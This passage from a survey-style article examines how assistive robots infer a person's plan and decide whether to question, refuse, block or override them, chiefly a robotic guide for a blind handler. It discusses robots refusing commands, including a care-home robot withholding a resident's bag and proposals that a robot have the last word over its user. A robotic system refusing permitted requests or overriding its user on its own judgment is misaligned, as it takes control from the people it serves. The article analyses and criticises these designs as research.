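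Incomplete plans make the answers harder to use. Suppose the handler answers yes to "Are you crossing at A?" The robot can't discard the hypothesis "going to the pharmacy, crossing not yet known", because that plan could still turn out to go over A. Mirsky and colleagues therefore use two rules:

- After a yes, keep every hypothesis with a plan that could still develop into a version of the plan in the question.
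- After a no, remove every hypothesis with a plan that is already a version of it. For example, a no to "Are you going to the pharmacy?" removes the routes over both A and B.

They prove that these rules never remove the correct hypothesis if it was on the original list and the answers are right.

The recogniser also has to choose what to ask. One method is to ask about the most probable plan. Another is to pick the question that leaves the least uncertainty on average, which Mirsky and colleagues measure by entropy. For a plan t, the recogniser calculates

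P(t) · Ent(hypotheses left after yes) + (1 − P(t)) · Ent(hypotheses left after no)

and asks about the plan with the lowest result. Entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

After the left turn in the pharmacy example, the four plans had probabilities of 0.543 (pharmacy by A), 0.074 (pharmacy by B), 0.350 (café) and 0.033 (station), an entropy of 1.45 bits. A yes-or-no question reduces entropy most when its two answers are closest to equally likely, so the best question here is whether the handler is crossing at A, which would leave 0.45 bits on average. Asking about the pharmacy would leave 0.49, the café 0.51, and the station 1.24.

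Mirsky and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated problem and on 35 logs of students using a virtual chemistry laboratory. A student who mixes substances A and B might be testing pairs or about to add C and D to the same flask. After seven actions in the chemistry logs, an average of 11,759 hypotheses remained. The entropy method needed 18.3 questions to narrow them down as far as possible, compared with 18.9 for asking about the most probable plan and 27.8 for asking about plans at random. Experts had labelled the correct hypothesis in each log, so students didn't have to answer the questions. On a street with four plausible plans, one or two questions should be enough.

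However, a robot deciding whether to override may need a different question from the one that removes the most uncertainty. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 for the pharmacy via A, 0.15 for the pharmacy via B, 0.5 for the café and 0.05 for the station. Under the entropy method, the robot would ask about the café. If the handler says no, the probability of the route via A rises to 0.6, and the robot has to ask again. The expected loss is 1.5, compared with 1.2 for saying nothing. Asking directly about A has a loss of 1, and either answer is enough for the robot to decide, because the roadworks affect only that route.

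### What interruptions cost people

The figure of 1 for a question is invented. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much a question actually disrupts a person. Thirty students each walked across an 8-by-8-metre space to one of four stations while remembering ten words, which they wrote down on arrival. Each station required a different coloured pen, which a robot brought. While the student was walking, the robot asked where they were going. Each student did one trial without a question and then 15 with one (450 trials with questions in total). The researchers varied the robot's distance from the student and the timing and wording of the question.

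The questions hardly affected memory. People recalled 75.3% of the words without a question and between 74.9% and 75.8% with one, depending on the condition. The only significant drop was in the share of written words that were correct, which fell from 97.9% to 95.7% when the robot asked from five metres away. But people rated the robot as significantly less helpful in every condition with a question, often by less than one point on a five-point scale.

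Asking "What station are you going to?" made the robot seem significantly more distracting than asking nothing, but asking yes-or-no questions about a particular station or shape did not. This suggests that "Are you crossing at A?" is a better question than "Where are you going?", but a robot can only ask it after inferring some likely plans.

The helpfulness result is weaker than it looks. Half of the score came from a statement that the information the person gave the robot was effective, but in the trial without a question, people had given it no information. That trial also always came first. An operator secretly had the robot fetch the right pen whatever the person answered, so the questions never improved the outcome. People might mind a question less if it saved them a wasted crossing.

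*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) also found that people kept up their performance when a robot interrupted them, and that the robot did its own task better when it chose when to interrupt. Neither finding transfers easily to a kerb. The corner is a better place to ask, because a blind handler at the kerb may be listening for cars, and a spoken question could mask them. The exchanges in Mannem and colleagues' study took about five seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in that time.

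### Proposing something else

A robot that refuses can also offer an alternative. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a simulation in which a robot can comply, refuse in four ways, ask for clarification, or propose something safer. To model people's reactions, they had participants rate written scenes. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it. The robot might say that it is worried someone will get hurt, or that it can't lift the crate safely but can fetch a dolly. Participants rated refusals that offered an alternative as the most trustworthy, and refusals that expressed concern as the most empathetic. However, they only read about these refusals, and none of them had a robot refuse them something they wanted.

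The dolly is an easy alternative to find because the supervisor has said what the job is. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, discuss a case where the robot has to guess the person's goal. Mohammed lives in a care home and has respiratory problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax and to bring his bag from another room. The bag may contain cigarettes, so the robot offers him chewing gum that is already in the room, but he insists on the bag.

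Paster and colleagues apply Mirsky and Stone's five stages:

1. The global objective is Mohammed's physical and mental health.
2. The local objective is to help him relax.
3. The robot knows three ways for him to relax: gum, meditation and smoking. Because he turned down the gum and insisted on the bag, it infers that he plans to smoke.
4. Smoking conflicts with his physical health, but a refusal could make his depression worse.
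5. The robot declines to bring the bag, apologises, and suggests meditation, gum or talking to a nurse.

They have not tested this on a robot, and they criticise it themselves. The bag might contain a phone that Mohammed wants to use to relax, but the robot's list of ways to relax doesn't include phones. He might also prefer to smoke, even knowing the risk to his health.

The robot's error would be to treat Mohammed's insistence as evidence that he wants cigarettes. Someone who wanted a phone would also turn down gum and ask again, so his insistence may do little to distinguish the two. Asking "What would you like from the bag?" would distinguish them much better, and the robot can safely wait for an answer. The proposed refusal also skips the mildest options on the scale. If Mohammed wanted his phone, the robot would be withholding his property and offering him gum for the second time.

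### Stopping or finding another way

If the robot does know the goal, it can look for another route instead of just refusing. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *R-HTN*, compare the two responses. R-HTN is a planner that breaks a task into smaller tasks until it reaches single actions, and it carries out each action before planning the next. Before each action, it checks a list of directives, such as "avoid hazard zones", against the present state and the state that the action would produce. The researchers tested three types of agent:

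- A Compliant agent ignores the directives.
- A Nonadaptive agent stops when its next step would violate one, and waits for a new command.
- An Adaptive agent replaces the step with the safe one that ends nearest to the destination.

In the main test, a simulated user sent five drones to different destinations on a 20-by-20 grid with ten hazard zones. The researchers varied how often the zones moved during the flight and ran 100 episodes for each setting.

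| Agent | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Hazard violations per episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Nonadaptive | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

Each move took one point from a drone's budget of 38, or 20 points if it involved a hazard zone. The Compliant drones therefore often ran out of points before they arrived, and used almost twice as many as the Adaptive ones. In a second test, a game character had to collect gold on a grid with monsters. The Compliant character died in more than half of the episodes, while the other two never died.

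There were no violations because, by design, the agents always knew where the hazards were and no hazard could appear on top of them. The number of destinations reached is more informative, but it exaggerates the disadvantage of stopping. A Nonadaptive drone that stopped gave up its destination, whereas a handler whose robot stops can give another command.

The Adaptive agent's method for choosing a step would also fail on the street with the two crossings. If A is closed, the safe steps that bring the handler closest to the pharmacy lead along the near pavement to the café, directly across the road from the pharmacy. From there, every step towards crossing B increases the distance to the pharmacy, so the robot would never reach B. The method works on the grid because there are always gaps between the hazard zones. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues note that where an agent could get trapped, it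 should choose only steps that begin a workable route to the destination.

The drones' user also states each destination, so the Adaptive agent never has to infer a goal. If a guide robot replanned towards a wrongly inferred goal, it could lead the handler to the wrong place. Even with the right goal, an unannounced detour can disorient a blind person in a way it can't disorient someone watching drones on a screen. A guide robot could stop as the Nonadaptive agent does, compute a new route as the Adaptive agent does, and propose it before moving.

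### Blending control

Some robots combine the person's command with their own instead of obeying or refusing it. In policy blending, the vehicle moves according to a weighted average of the person's and the robot's motor commands. Near obstacles, the robot's weight can grow so large that the person's command has almost no effect. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* (Jiang, Warnell and Stone, 2021) combines the two earlier, when the vehicle chooses its next goal, which is a point about two metres away rather than the person's final destination.

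The method works in three steps. First, the program turns the joystick command into a target point G_u, two metres from the wheelchair in the direction the person wants. It then moves this point away from obstacles:

G_b = G_u + l · (v_i + k·v_r) / |v_i + k·v_r|

Here v_r points away from nearby obstacles, and v_i follows the recent movement of the person's target to keep the path smooth. The constant k is 1.1, which gives obstacles slightly more influence. The program chooses the distance l, up to a fixed limit, that puts the new target G_b in the safest spot. A path planner then drives the wheelchair towards G_b.

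Twenty people drove a simulated wheelchair through a doorway with each system, following a path on the floor that neither system had information about. With a clear doorway, the systems performed about equally. When two pedestrians stood near the door, drivers had to back up 2.29 times on average with policy blending and 0.12 times with goal blending. The wheelchair never hit anything with either system. On average, drivers agreed that goal blending was responsive and disagreed that policy blending was.

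A robot can keep someone safe without taking away their control, but only when there is a safe version of what they want to do. Goal blending suits a handler who is drifting towards the edge of the pavement, and the robot doesn't need to know where they are going. It can't help decide whether to cross at A, because a compromise between staying on the kerb and crossing would leave the handler in the road. Policy blending, though nominally mild, can also turn into a block, as it did when the driver kept steering towards the door and the wheelchair did not follow.

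Mirsky and Stone likewise distinguish between correcting a drift and stopping for a car. When a car is coming, they would have the robot stop the handler with "a reasonable amount of force", adjusted to the person so that the stop doesn't hurt them. Blocking requires the least knowledge of the person's plan but the most care in how the robot moves, since a sudden pull could make someone fall.

### Who has the last word

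If the handler hears the robot's reason and still wants to go, either the robot or the handler must yield. Slavkovik and colleagues list the refusals that a user should be able to overturn.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user overturn it? |
| --- | --- |
| The task isn't feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
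| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

They argue that autonomous machines are sometimes wrong, and that leaving people no way to overrule them would be irresponsible. The machine has to justify its refusal before the user claims authority and accepts liability. If it refuses for safety reasons, it has to provide a safety analysis. Refusals on ethical or legal grounds require a longer exchange in which the user contests the machine's reasons.

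Mirsky and Stone want a robot that can "have the last word in specific, hazardous scenarios". Smart canes and phone apps, they say, can advise a person in danger but can't physically enforce a decision. In their example, the robot should refuse to cross even if the handler insists. If the handler could overturn a refusal by repeating the command, the refusal would fail whenever the handler was confident and wrong. Mirsky's later paper leaves ultimate control with people, but mainly with the designers who set the robot's thresholds, which doesn't help a handler at the kerb who thinks the robot has made a mistake.

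Blind people's views give some support both to leaving the person in control and to letting the robot override them. In *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of navigation robots, all the participants wanted to be able to intervene with commands, and one said that "people should be the ones in control". Participants in *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025) wanted detailed control even when the robot could do more by itself. But in *Do Looks Matter?* (Cohav, Gong and colleagues, 2025), one concern people raised about robotic guide dogs was that they might lack intelligent disobedience. Wanting to choose the route is consistent with wanting the robot to refuse to walk into traffic.

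The two positions conflict less if a refusal lasts only as long as the danger. When a car is coming, the robot can stop, say why, and go once the car has passed. The handler loses a few seconds, less than it would take to establish authority and accept liability. If the robot objects only because A has no signal, waiting won't remove the objection. The handler has time to hear the reason and decide, so Slavkovik and colleagues' rule for the user's own safety makes more sense here.

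The hardest case is when the robot detects a car and the handler is sure there isn't one. If the robot is right, deferring to the handler could kill them. If a sensor is faulty, a robot that can overrule the handler could keep them at the kerb indefinitely. Declining and blocking differ most in this case. If the robot only declines to cross, the handler can let go of the handle and cross with a cane or a passer-by's help, but a robot that blocks them by force removes that option.

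## Planners that combine recognition with action

A robot could run the stages described so far in sequence: infer the plan, check it, decide whether to intervene, and only then work out what to do. This can leave the robot too little time to act. Freedman points out in *Integrating Planning and Recognition to Close the Interaction Loop* that Ramírez and Geffner's recogniser becomes accurate only when it has the final actions to work with, by which time the person has almost finished. Each program in the sequence also takes time to run, and a robot that has to respond quickly may only get through the first few.

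Faster or better programs can't fully solve this, because different plans often begin with the same actions. *Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction* (Freedman, Fung and colleagues, 2019) uses a measure of this overlap from Keren, Gal and Karpas called worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of opening actions that optimal plans for two different goals can share. On the street with the two crossings, the shortest routes to the café and the station share their first 100 metres. A handler walking at 1.2 metres a second takes 83 seconds to cover that distance, and until then nobody could tell from the walk alone which of the two is the goal. If the handler avoids the unsignalled crossing, the routes to the pharmacy and the station share 200 metres, or nearly three minutes of walking.

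Waiting does little harm if the robot can respond instantly, for example by stopping the handler at the kerb. The delay matters when the robot needs time to respond, for example to fetch something, or when the best place to respond is earlier on the route, such as a corner where the handler could still choose another street.

Several researchers have therefore built systems that start to act while more than one plan is still possible. Nearly all of them were designing robots to help with the inferred plan, so their systems would need some changes to oppose one.

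### Acting on what the likely goals have in common

If a robot doesn't know which of several goals a person has, it can start on whatever those goals share. Freedman and Fukunaga (2015), in *Integration of Planning with Plan Recognition Using Classical Planners*, turned this into a calculation. The recogniser takes a list of possible goals, a description of the available actions and the actions observed so far, and gives each goal a posterior by Ramírez and Geffner's method. Each goal is a set of conditions. The necessity of a condition p is the total posterior of the goals that include it:

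N(p) = Σ P(G | O), over all goals G that contain p

Suppose someone is setting a table for soup (probability 0.5), a roast (0.3) or a board game (0.2). Both meals require a glass at each place, so that condition has a necessity of 0.8. A soup bowl at each place has a necessity of only 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the robot puts out the glasses but not the bowls.

The conditions that pass the threshold become the robot's own goal, in one of three ways:

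- An assistive robot tries to make them true.
- An adversarial robot tries to make them false.
- An independent robot makes them true and also does a separate task of its own.

*Roles that Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition with Planning Can Play* (Freedman and Zilberstein, 2018) takes its examples from video games, where an enemy, a companion and a bystander would each need one of these responses.

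The robot runs the same planner again to find its own actions. This time the planner chooses a pair of actions at every step, one for the robot and one for the person, and either of them may do nothing. Freedman and Fukunaga call the resulting plan optimistic because the person has not been told about it and may do something else. They proposed the method without testing it. Freedman and Zilberstein (2017), in *Integration of Planning with Recognition for Responsive Interaction Using Classical Planners*, developed the method so that recognition and planning each use the other's intermediate results, and proposed a way to measure how much a person gains from the interaction.

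Necessities suit tasks with many parts, such as setting a table or assembling furniture. They are much less useful on a walk, because a person can only end it in one place. The pharmacy, the café and the station are separate end conditions, so the necessity of each equals the posterior of that goal. After the left turn in the earlier example, the pharmacy had a posterior of 0.617. A robot with a threshold of 0.6 would set off for the pharmacy, and one with a threshold of 0.7 would do nothing, so the method is reduced to guessing the most likely goal. Freedman and Fukunaga suggest using landmarks as intermediate goals instead. On the street with the two crossings, every route passes the 50-metre point, so that landmark has a necessity of 1, but the handler would have walked there anyway.

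Freedman and Fukunaga also changed the recogniser to produce useful results earlier. One change is to multiply the cost-based likelihood by the number of optimal plans, so that both cost and count matter. This corrects the error described earlier for a café with four equally short routes, only one of which starts with a left turn. The other change is a prior that varies with time:

P_t(G) = P(G) · exp(γ · f(G, t)) / Z

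Here f shrinks as time t passes, γ sets the strength of the effect, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. One suggested choice for f is the cost of the goal minus t, or zero if that is negative. Distant goals then get a higher prior at the start, and the effect fades as the person goes on. Freedman and Fukunaga added this prior because they found that the standard method favours goals with short plans. However, the logistic form of the formula compares two plans for the same goal, so the length of the journey cancels out and the new prior could be correcting a bias that isn't there.

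This could change a decision to override. In the left-turn example, the lowest-cost plans for the pharmacy, café and station have costs of 10, 9 and 11. With γ at 0.5 and t at 1, the posterior of the pharmacy rises from 0.617 to 0.698, and the probability of the plan "pharmacy by A" from 0.543 to 0.615. That probability is now above the threshold for overriding, which was 0.556 with the roadworks beyond A. A setting chosen to make a helpful robot start sooner would therefore lead this robot to turn the handler round at the corner on the same evidence.

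### PRETCIL and its demonstration

Freedman, Fung and colleagues built necessities into a complete loop called PRETCIL, short for "Planning and Recognition Together Close the Interaction Loop". Their version played a turn-based game with letter blocks. The user had a word in mind and stacked blocks to spell it from top to bottom, and the agent tried to help without being told the word. The user and the agent could each hold one block at a time. On each turn, the agent went through these steps:

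1. It identified the user's action, which was easy because every action was a key press or mouse click.
2. It updated the probability of each word on a fixed list, using Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method.
3. It collected the conditions whose necessity passed a threshold τ and made them an intermediate goal.
4. It computed a joint plan for reaching that goal, with turns for the user as well as for itself.
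5. It took its own next action in that plan.
6. If the user's next action matched the plan, it carried on. If not, it went back to recognition.

An operator manually set τ and the head start, which was the number of turns the user took before the agent joined in.

The words "mother" and "father" show why τ is hard to set. Both end in "ther", so both need T on H, H on E and E on R. Suppose "mother" has a probability of 0.45 and "father" 0.35.

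| Threshold τ | What the agent tries to build |
| --- | --- |
| Above 0.8 | Nothing |
| Above 0.45, up to 0.8 | "ther" |
| Above 0.35, up to 0.45 | "mother" |
| 0.35 or less | "mother" and "father" in the same stack |

In the last row, the agent would have to put both O and A directly on top of T, which is impossible, so the planner finds no plan and the agent does nothing. Freedman and colleagues had this problem when the threshold was too low. A threshold above 0.5 prevents such conflicts, because no word needs both O and A on top of T, so their necessities can't both exceed 0.5. But a high threshold often leaves the agent with nothing to do.

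The head start had a larger effect. With no head start, the agent sometimes picked conditions that were possible but wrong, and its actions made no sense to the user. One more observation would often have ruled out the wrong words. With a long head start, the user had already done so much that the agent's help was less useful.

Freedman and colleagues showed the system at a planning conference in July 2019, where about fifteen people watched or played over an hour. They presented it as a demonstration, not an experiment, and reported only general observations. In a few sessions the agent picked up a block that the user needed, then failed to find a plan and did nothing for the rest of the game, so the user couldn't finish the word. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the agent a default goal of holding no blocks, so that it at least doesn't keep them from the user.

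A guide robot needs a much more careful default for when its planner fails. Halfway across a road, standing still is one of the worst things it could do, and letting go of the handler could be just as bad. Doing nothing is safe only in some places, so the designer would have to specify a fallback for each of the others, such as continuing to the nearest pavement.

In the demonstration, the agent's own moves also became evidence about the user. Freedman and colleagues recorded them as observations because they changed the arrangement of the blocks. When the agent guessed wrong, its mistaken moves distorted the next round of recognition. A guide robot that steers towards crossing B could have the same problem. If the handler goes along with it and the robot counts those steps as the handler's choice, the robot's own steering raises the probability of "pharmacy by B". The robot should give much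 less weight to movements it caused.

Some users also began to choose moves that the recogniser could interpret, and treated the game as a puzzle about how to communicate with it. That might be harmless in a game, but a handler who finds that the robot objects when they pause near crossing A might stop pausing there, even though they were pausing to listen to traffic.

One user read the agent's debugging output, which listed its predictions of the user's moves, and said the list would have explained the agent's odd behaviour. Freedman and colleagues had not had the agent negotiate with users because frequent exchanges would add to users' mental load. They also warn that explanations could make people feel bound to follow the agent's plan.

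PRETCIL is meant to work with other recognisers, so a language model could do the recognition. But if the model dropped the right goal too early, as GPT-5.4 often did in the tests by Gusmão and colleagues, the agent would work towards the conditions that the remaining goals share and could omit some that the true goal needs. Language models are also slow, and the delays would add up because PRETCIL has to repeat the recognition whenever the user departs from the joint plan.

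### Pike

*Concurrent Plan Recognition and Execution for Human-Robot Teams* (Levine and Williams, 2014) presents Pike, a system designed for settings such as aircraft factories. Pike avoids planning during the interaction by working from a plan written in advance, with alternatives built in. This plan is its main input, a network of the person's and the robot's actions, the time limits, and the points where one of them has to choose. Pike makes the robot's choices but can only observe the person's. It also receives a description of the starting and final states, and regular updates about the state of the world.

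In their example, Alice is making breakfast with a robot's help and has to leave in seven minutes. The network has these choices for the drink:

- Alice gets a mug or a glass.
- The robot gets coffee grounds or juice.
- Alice makes coffee or pours juice.

The choices depend on each other. Pouring coffee requires a mug and grounds, and pouring juice requires a glass and juice. Pike represents each of these dependencies as a causal link from the action that produces something to the later action that needs it. Each link is labeled with the choices under which it holds. For example, the link from getting the mug to pouring the coffee holds only if Alice chose the mug. The plan works only if every action that takes place has at least one link that holds for each thing the action requires.

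Pike uses the same set of rules to infer Alice's plan and choose the robot's action. If Alice picks up the mug, she won't have the glass she needs for juice, so Pike removes "pour juice" from her options and infers that she is making coffee. Coffee needs grounds, which only the robot can supply, so Pike also removes "get juice" from the robot's options.

Pike uses time limits in the same way. The second half of breakfast is either a bagel with cream cheese or cereal with milk. Making coffee and toasting a bagel together take more than seven minutes, so if Alice picks up the mug, Pike infers that she will have cereal, and the robot gets the milk. If she picks up the glass, she has time for either. If the toaster then breaks, the bagel option loses a link it depends on, and Pike again infers cereal.

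Pike does most of this computation before the interaction begins. It works out which actions must come before others, extracts the causal links, and looks for threats, which are actions that would undo something a later action needs. It then compiles these results into a database of the combinations of choices that can succeed. During the interaction, it deletes combinations as people act or conditions change. It makes a choice for the robot only if at least one complete plan would remain.

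Levine and Williams measured Pike's speed on randomly generated networks with up to about 10,000 possible combinations of choices. Pike usually made decisions quickly enough to respond as events happened, and it got faster as the options narrowed. Compilation was less reliably fast, and some networks ran into a ten-minute limit. A network with N choices of d options each and L causal links needs Nd + L assumptions in the database, and the number of combinations of these assumptions can grow exponentially. Pike reduces L by dropping links that others make redundant. Slow compilation may be acceptable for a guide robot on a familiar walk, because the robot can compile the night before.

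They also ran the drinks half of the breakfast on a real robot arm. Cameras tracked the objects, and if the mug moved without the robot touching it, the program treated this as the person getting the mug. That rule works when the person is certain to be making a drink, but if someone had moved the mug to wipe the counter, the robot would have misinterpreted the movement and offered them coffee grounds.

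Pike can handle only what its network contains, and it reports failure if the person does something else. Freedman objects that this suits factories but not daily life, where a person may answer the phone in the middle of cooking. In *A Human Factors Analysis of Proactive Support in Human-robot Teaming*, Zhang, Narayanan and colleagues (2015) add that even a moderate number of choices can make the approach impractical. Ten independent choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations.

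*Watching and Acting Together* (Levine and Williams, 2018) kept the same basis for Pike's choices. Levine's later doctoral thesis, summarised in MIT CSAIL's *Risk-bounded Coordination of Human-Robot Teams through Concurrent Intent Recognition and Adaptation*, added probabilities for what the person intends. MIT CSAIL's project page *Ph.D Research* describes the aim as choices that are "safe enough" and fit the person's intentions better. In planning, "safe enough" usually means that the probability of failure stays below a fixed limit. Unlike such a limit, the threshold rule for overriding also weighs how serious each mistake would be.

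### Agreeing on the plan first

Geib, Craenen and Petrick took a more cautious approach in 2016. According to Freedman and Zilberstein's 2018 paper, the 2016 robot breaks the actions it observes into tasks and subtasks to identify what the person is doing, then predicts the next subtasks. It checks this prediction with the person and asks permission to do some of those subtasks itself. If the person agrees, the robot uses a planner to work out how to do them without getting in the person's way.

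Asking the person to confirm their plan keeps the robot from acting on a plan they never had, provided that they understand the question and answer it correctly. The drawback is the number of questions. With the roadworks beyond crossing A, doing nothing at the corner had an expected loss of 2.17, and each question had a loss of 1. If the robot asks one question to confirm the plan and another for permission to change it, the loss is 2, only slightly less than doing nothing. It would do better to combine them: "If you're crossing at A, the far pavement is blocked. Shall we use B?"

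Freedman and colleagues point out another limit. Once the robot and the person have agreed, the robot stops trying to recognise the person's plan and just carries out its own part. If the handler agrees to go to the pharmacy and then decides to get coffee instead, the robot continues towards the pharmacy until somebody stops it.

### Averaging over the possible goals

A robot can also choose the action that is best on average across all the goals the person might have. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) develops this approach for shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot control the same movement. It treats the problem as planning when one fact, the person's goal, is hidden, and uses the person's commands as evidence about that goal.

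Finding the best policy for such a problem takes far too much computation. Hindsight optimisation simplifies it by assuming that the robot will learn the goal immediately after its next action. The robot then needs only the cost Q_G(s, a) of taking action a in the present state s and going on to goal G in the best way. It chooses the action with the lowest average:

a* = argmin over a of Σ P(G | O) · Q_G(s, a)

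When all the likely goals lie in the same direction, the robot can help at once without knowing which one is right. But the simplifying assumption that the robot will learn the goal whatever it does also means that it never acts just to find out the goal, so it would have no reason to ask a question.

The averages can also favour drastic actions when there is little evidence. Suppose the handler is at the near kerb of crossing A and is going to either the pharmacy or the café. Cost is the number of metres walked.

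| Next action | If the goal is the pharmacy | If the goal is the café |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross at A | 60 m | 70 m |
| Continue on the near pavement | 260 m | 50 m |

Crossing by mistake adds 20 metres, for going over and back, while missing the crossing adds 200. The robot would therefore lead the handler across the road whenever the probability that the handler is going to the pharmacy is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the designer adds a penalty of 250 for each use of an unsignalled crossing, the total for crossing becomes 310 if the destination is the pharmacy and 570 if it is the café, and the robot continues along the near pavement whatever the probabilities are. Changing a single number in the cost function can therefore switch a robot of this kind from assisting to overriding.

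In their user study, Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with the more common approach of predicting one goal and blending the person's commands with movement towards it. People completed the tasks faster and gave fewer commands with hindsight optimisation. But their ratings were mixed, and they described a trade-off between finishing quickly and staying in control. The robot in this study was helping people do what they wanted, so a handler whose robot works against their chosen route may mind the loss of control more.

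### How people responded to unrequested help

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people are better off with a robot that acts on an inferred goal. Sixteen volunteers each steered a simulated robot through an office building after a disaster. They had to find two casualties, one of them badly hurt, bring them to medical rooms, fetch medical kits and solve puzzles that represented treatment. A second robot, called Mary, worked alongside them and chose its own tasks.

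Both versions of Mary adapted to the volunteer's current goal. The basic version relied on the volunteer to report it. The proactive version could also infer it from two cameras in the building, using Ramírez and Geffner's method. It acted on the most likely goal once that goal's probability passed a threshold. If the cameras showed the volunteer's robot heading for a medical room, Mary could infer that the robot was carrying the badly hurt casualty, then stop searching and fetch a medical kit. Volunteers could tell Mary to give up a task if they wanted to do it themselves.

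Teams with the proactive Mary finished the whole task significantly faster. Volunteers reported their goals to her much less often and rated her as a better and more effective teammate. Each volunteer worked with only one version, so no one compared the two directly. The difference in trust was not significant.

Some of the statistics are weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They report p < 0.01 for the proactive group's better puzzle scores, but their test statistic, F(1, 14) = 4.64, corresponds to about 0.049. They also report p < 0.01 for total time, which works out at about 0.012. They treat slightly higher reports of mental workload as confirming that proactive help is more demanding, although that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.404).

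The result most relevant to overriding may be that the proactive Mary didn't significantly shorten the time to treat the badly hurt casualty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may have been unwilling to trust her with the most important task. If so, people may accept a robot's guesses about errands more readily than its guesses about danger, where an override matters most.

Mary's mistakes were also easy to correct. Zhang and colleagues list behaviour that could have confused her, such as delivering medical kits before finding anyone or walking to a medical room empty-handed. Mary never prevented anyone from acting, so at worst she would have made a pointless trip while the volunteer carried on.

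### From helping with a plan to opposing it

These systems differ in how they treat a person's future actions, and this determines what each would need before it could override that person.

| Design | The person's next actions | What an override would also need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Necessities, PRETCIL | The planner chooses them | Predictions the planner can't change |
| Pike | Only those that keep the plan workable | A model of what the person wrongly expects to work |
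| Negotiated plans | The person confirms them | A check for flaws, and recognition after the agreement |
| Hindsight optimisation | The robot estimates them for each goal | The cost of harm, and of interfering |

An override should keep the person's goal and remove one step of their plan. The adversarial response is meant to oppose someone, but it doesn't suit an override because it works against the goal itself. If the handler is probably going to the pharmacy, an adversarial robot tries to stop them from reaching it, whichever crossing they use.

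Adding safety to the assistive response doesn't work either. Suppose a car is approaching crossing A, and the robot's goal is for the handler to be at the pharmacy and unhurt. The joint planner can choose the handler's actions as well as the robot's, so it finds an easy plan in which the handler walks on to B and crosses at the lights while the robot walks alongside. If the handler turns towards the kerb instead, the monitor detects a mismatch and the planner makes a new plan in which the handler steps back. Both plans are valid without the robot having to stop the handler.

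To fix this, the designer would have to stop the planner from choosing the handler's actions. The planner could assume that the handler takes the next step of the predicted plan unless the robot intervenes, for example by standing still or giving a warning. The handler then reaches the pharmacy unhurt only in plans where the robot intervenes. PRETCIL would also have to allow for mistakes by the user. At present it treats an unexpected move only as a sign that it may have misread the user's goal.

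Pike has a more basic problem, because its inference depends on the person having a workable plan. Suppose Alice picks up the mug and means to have a bagel, but hasn't noticed the time. Pike has ruled out the bagel because it can't be ready in seven minutes. The robot therefore gets the milk while Alice looks for the cream cheese, and nobody tells her she will be late. In the roadworks example, Pike would rule out the route over A as soon as the robot learned of the blockage. It would then infer that a handler going to the pharmacy must mean to use B, even though the handler hasn't heard about the roadworks and is still heading for A.

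Pike reports failure when no workable plan remains, but only after the person has made the choice that ruined the plan. That may be soon enough when the result is a wasted bagel, but it is too late when the choice is to step off a kerb into the road. Adding probabilities to Pike would help only if they covered choices that make the plan fail.

One remedy would be to run two copies of the network, one with the handler's beliefs and one with the robot's, like the two descriptions of the world that Shvo and colleagues use. With the roadworks, the route over A remains in the handler's copy but not in the robot's. The robot should mention the causal link on which the two copies differ, which here is whether the pavement beyond A is clear.

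The robot would still have to find out what the handler believes, and a difference between the two copies doesn't show which is right. The robot's record of the roadworks may be a week old, and the handler may have walked past yesterday and found the pavement open. If the robot told the handler what it has on record and when it got that information, the handler could correct it before being led the long way round.

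## What goes wrong when the inferred plan is wrong

A robot can stop a handler needlessly because it is wrong about the street or about the handler's plan. If its record of the roadworks is out of date, the handler may be able to correct it. A mistake about the plan is harder to notice, because everything the robot says about the street may be true. For example, the robot may correctly report that the pavement beyond crossing A is blocked when the handler never intended to cross there.

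### Timid and aggressive help

*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) measured how much a wrong prediction matters when a robot takes over part of a movement. Eight students steered a robot arm by moving their own bodies, and always had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. The robot predicted the correct target in half of the trials. In the rest, it predicted that the student wanted the nearer object, so it moved towards that object until the student had steered clearly towards the other one.

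The robot helped in one of two styles. In the timid style, it helped more as its confidence grew but never took over completely. In the aggressive style, it took full control as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and about 30 seconds longer when the robot's prediction was wrong than when it was right. When the robot was wrong, timid help was faster. When it was right, the style made little difference to easy grasps, but every student finished the hard ones sooner with aggressive help. Aggressive help was 19 seconds slower over all the trials, but the robot was wrong half the time by design. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help would be faster if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. Those two figures imply that aggressive help lost roughly 48 seconds when the robot was wrong and saved roughly 9 when it was right.

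That ratio applies to a robot arm and a table. It is closer to the threshold for the roadworks than to the threshold for an approaching car, where the robot can be justified in overriding the person even if it is wrong most of the time.

The students also corrected the robot quickly, pushing against the arm when it moved towards the wrong object. This lowered the robot's confidence and gave them back control. A handler can pull on the handle in the same way, but only if they can tell that the robot is taking them somewhere they don't want to go.

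### Actions that fit more than one plan

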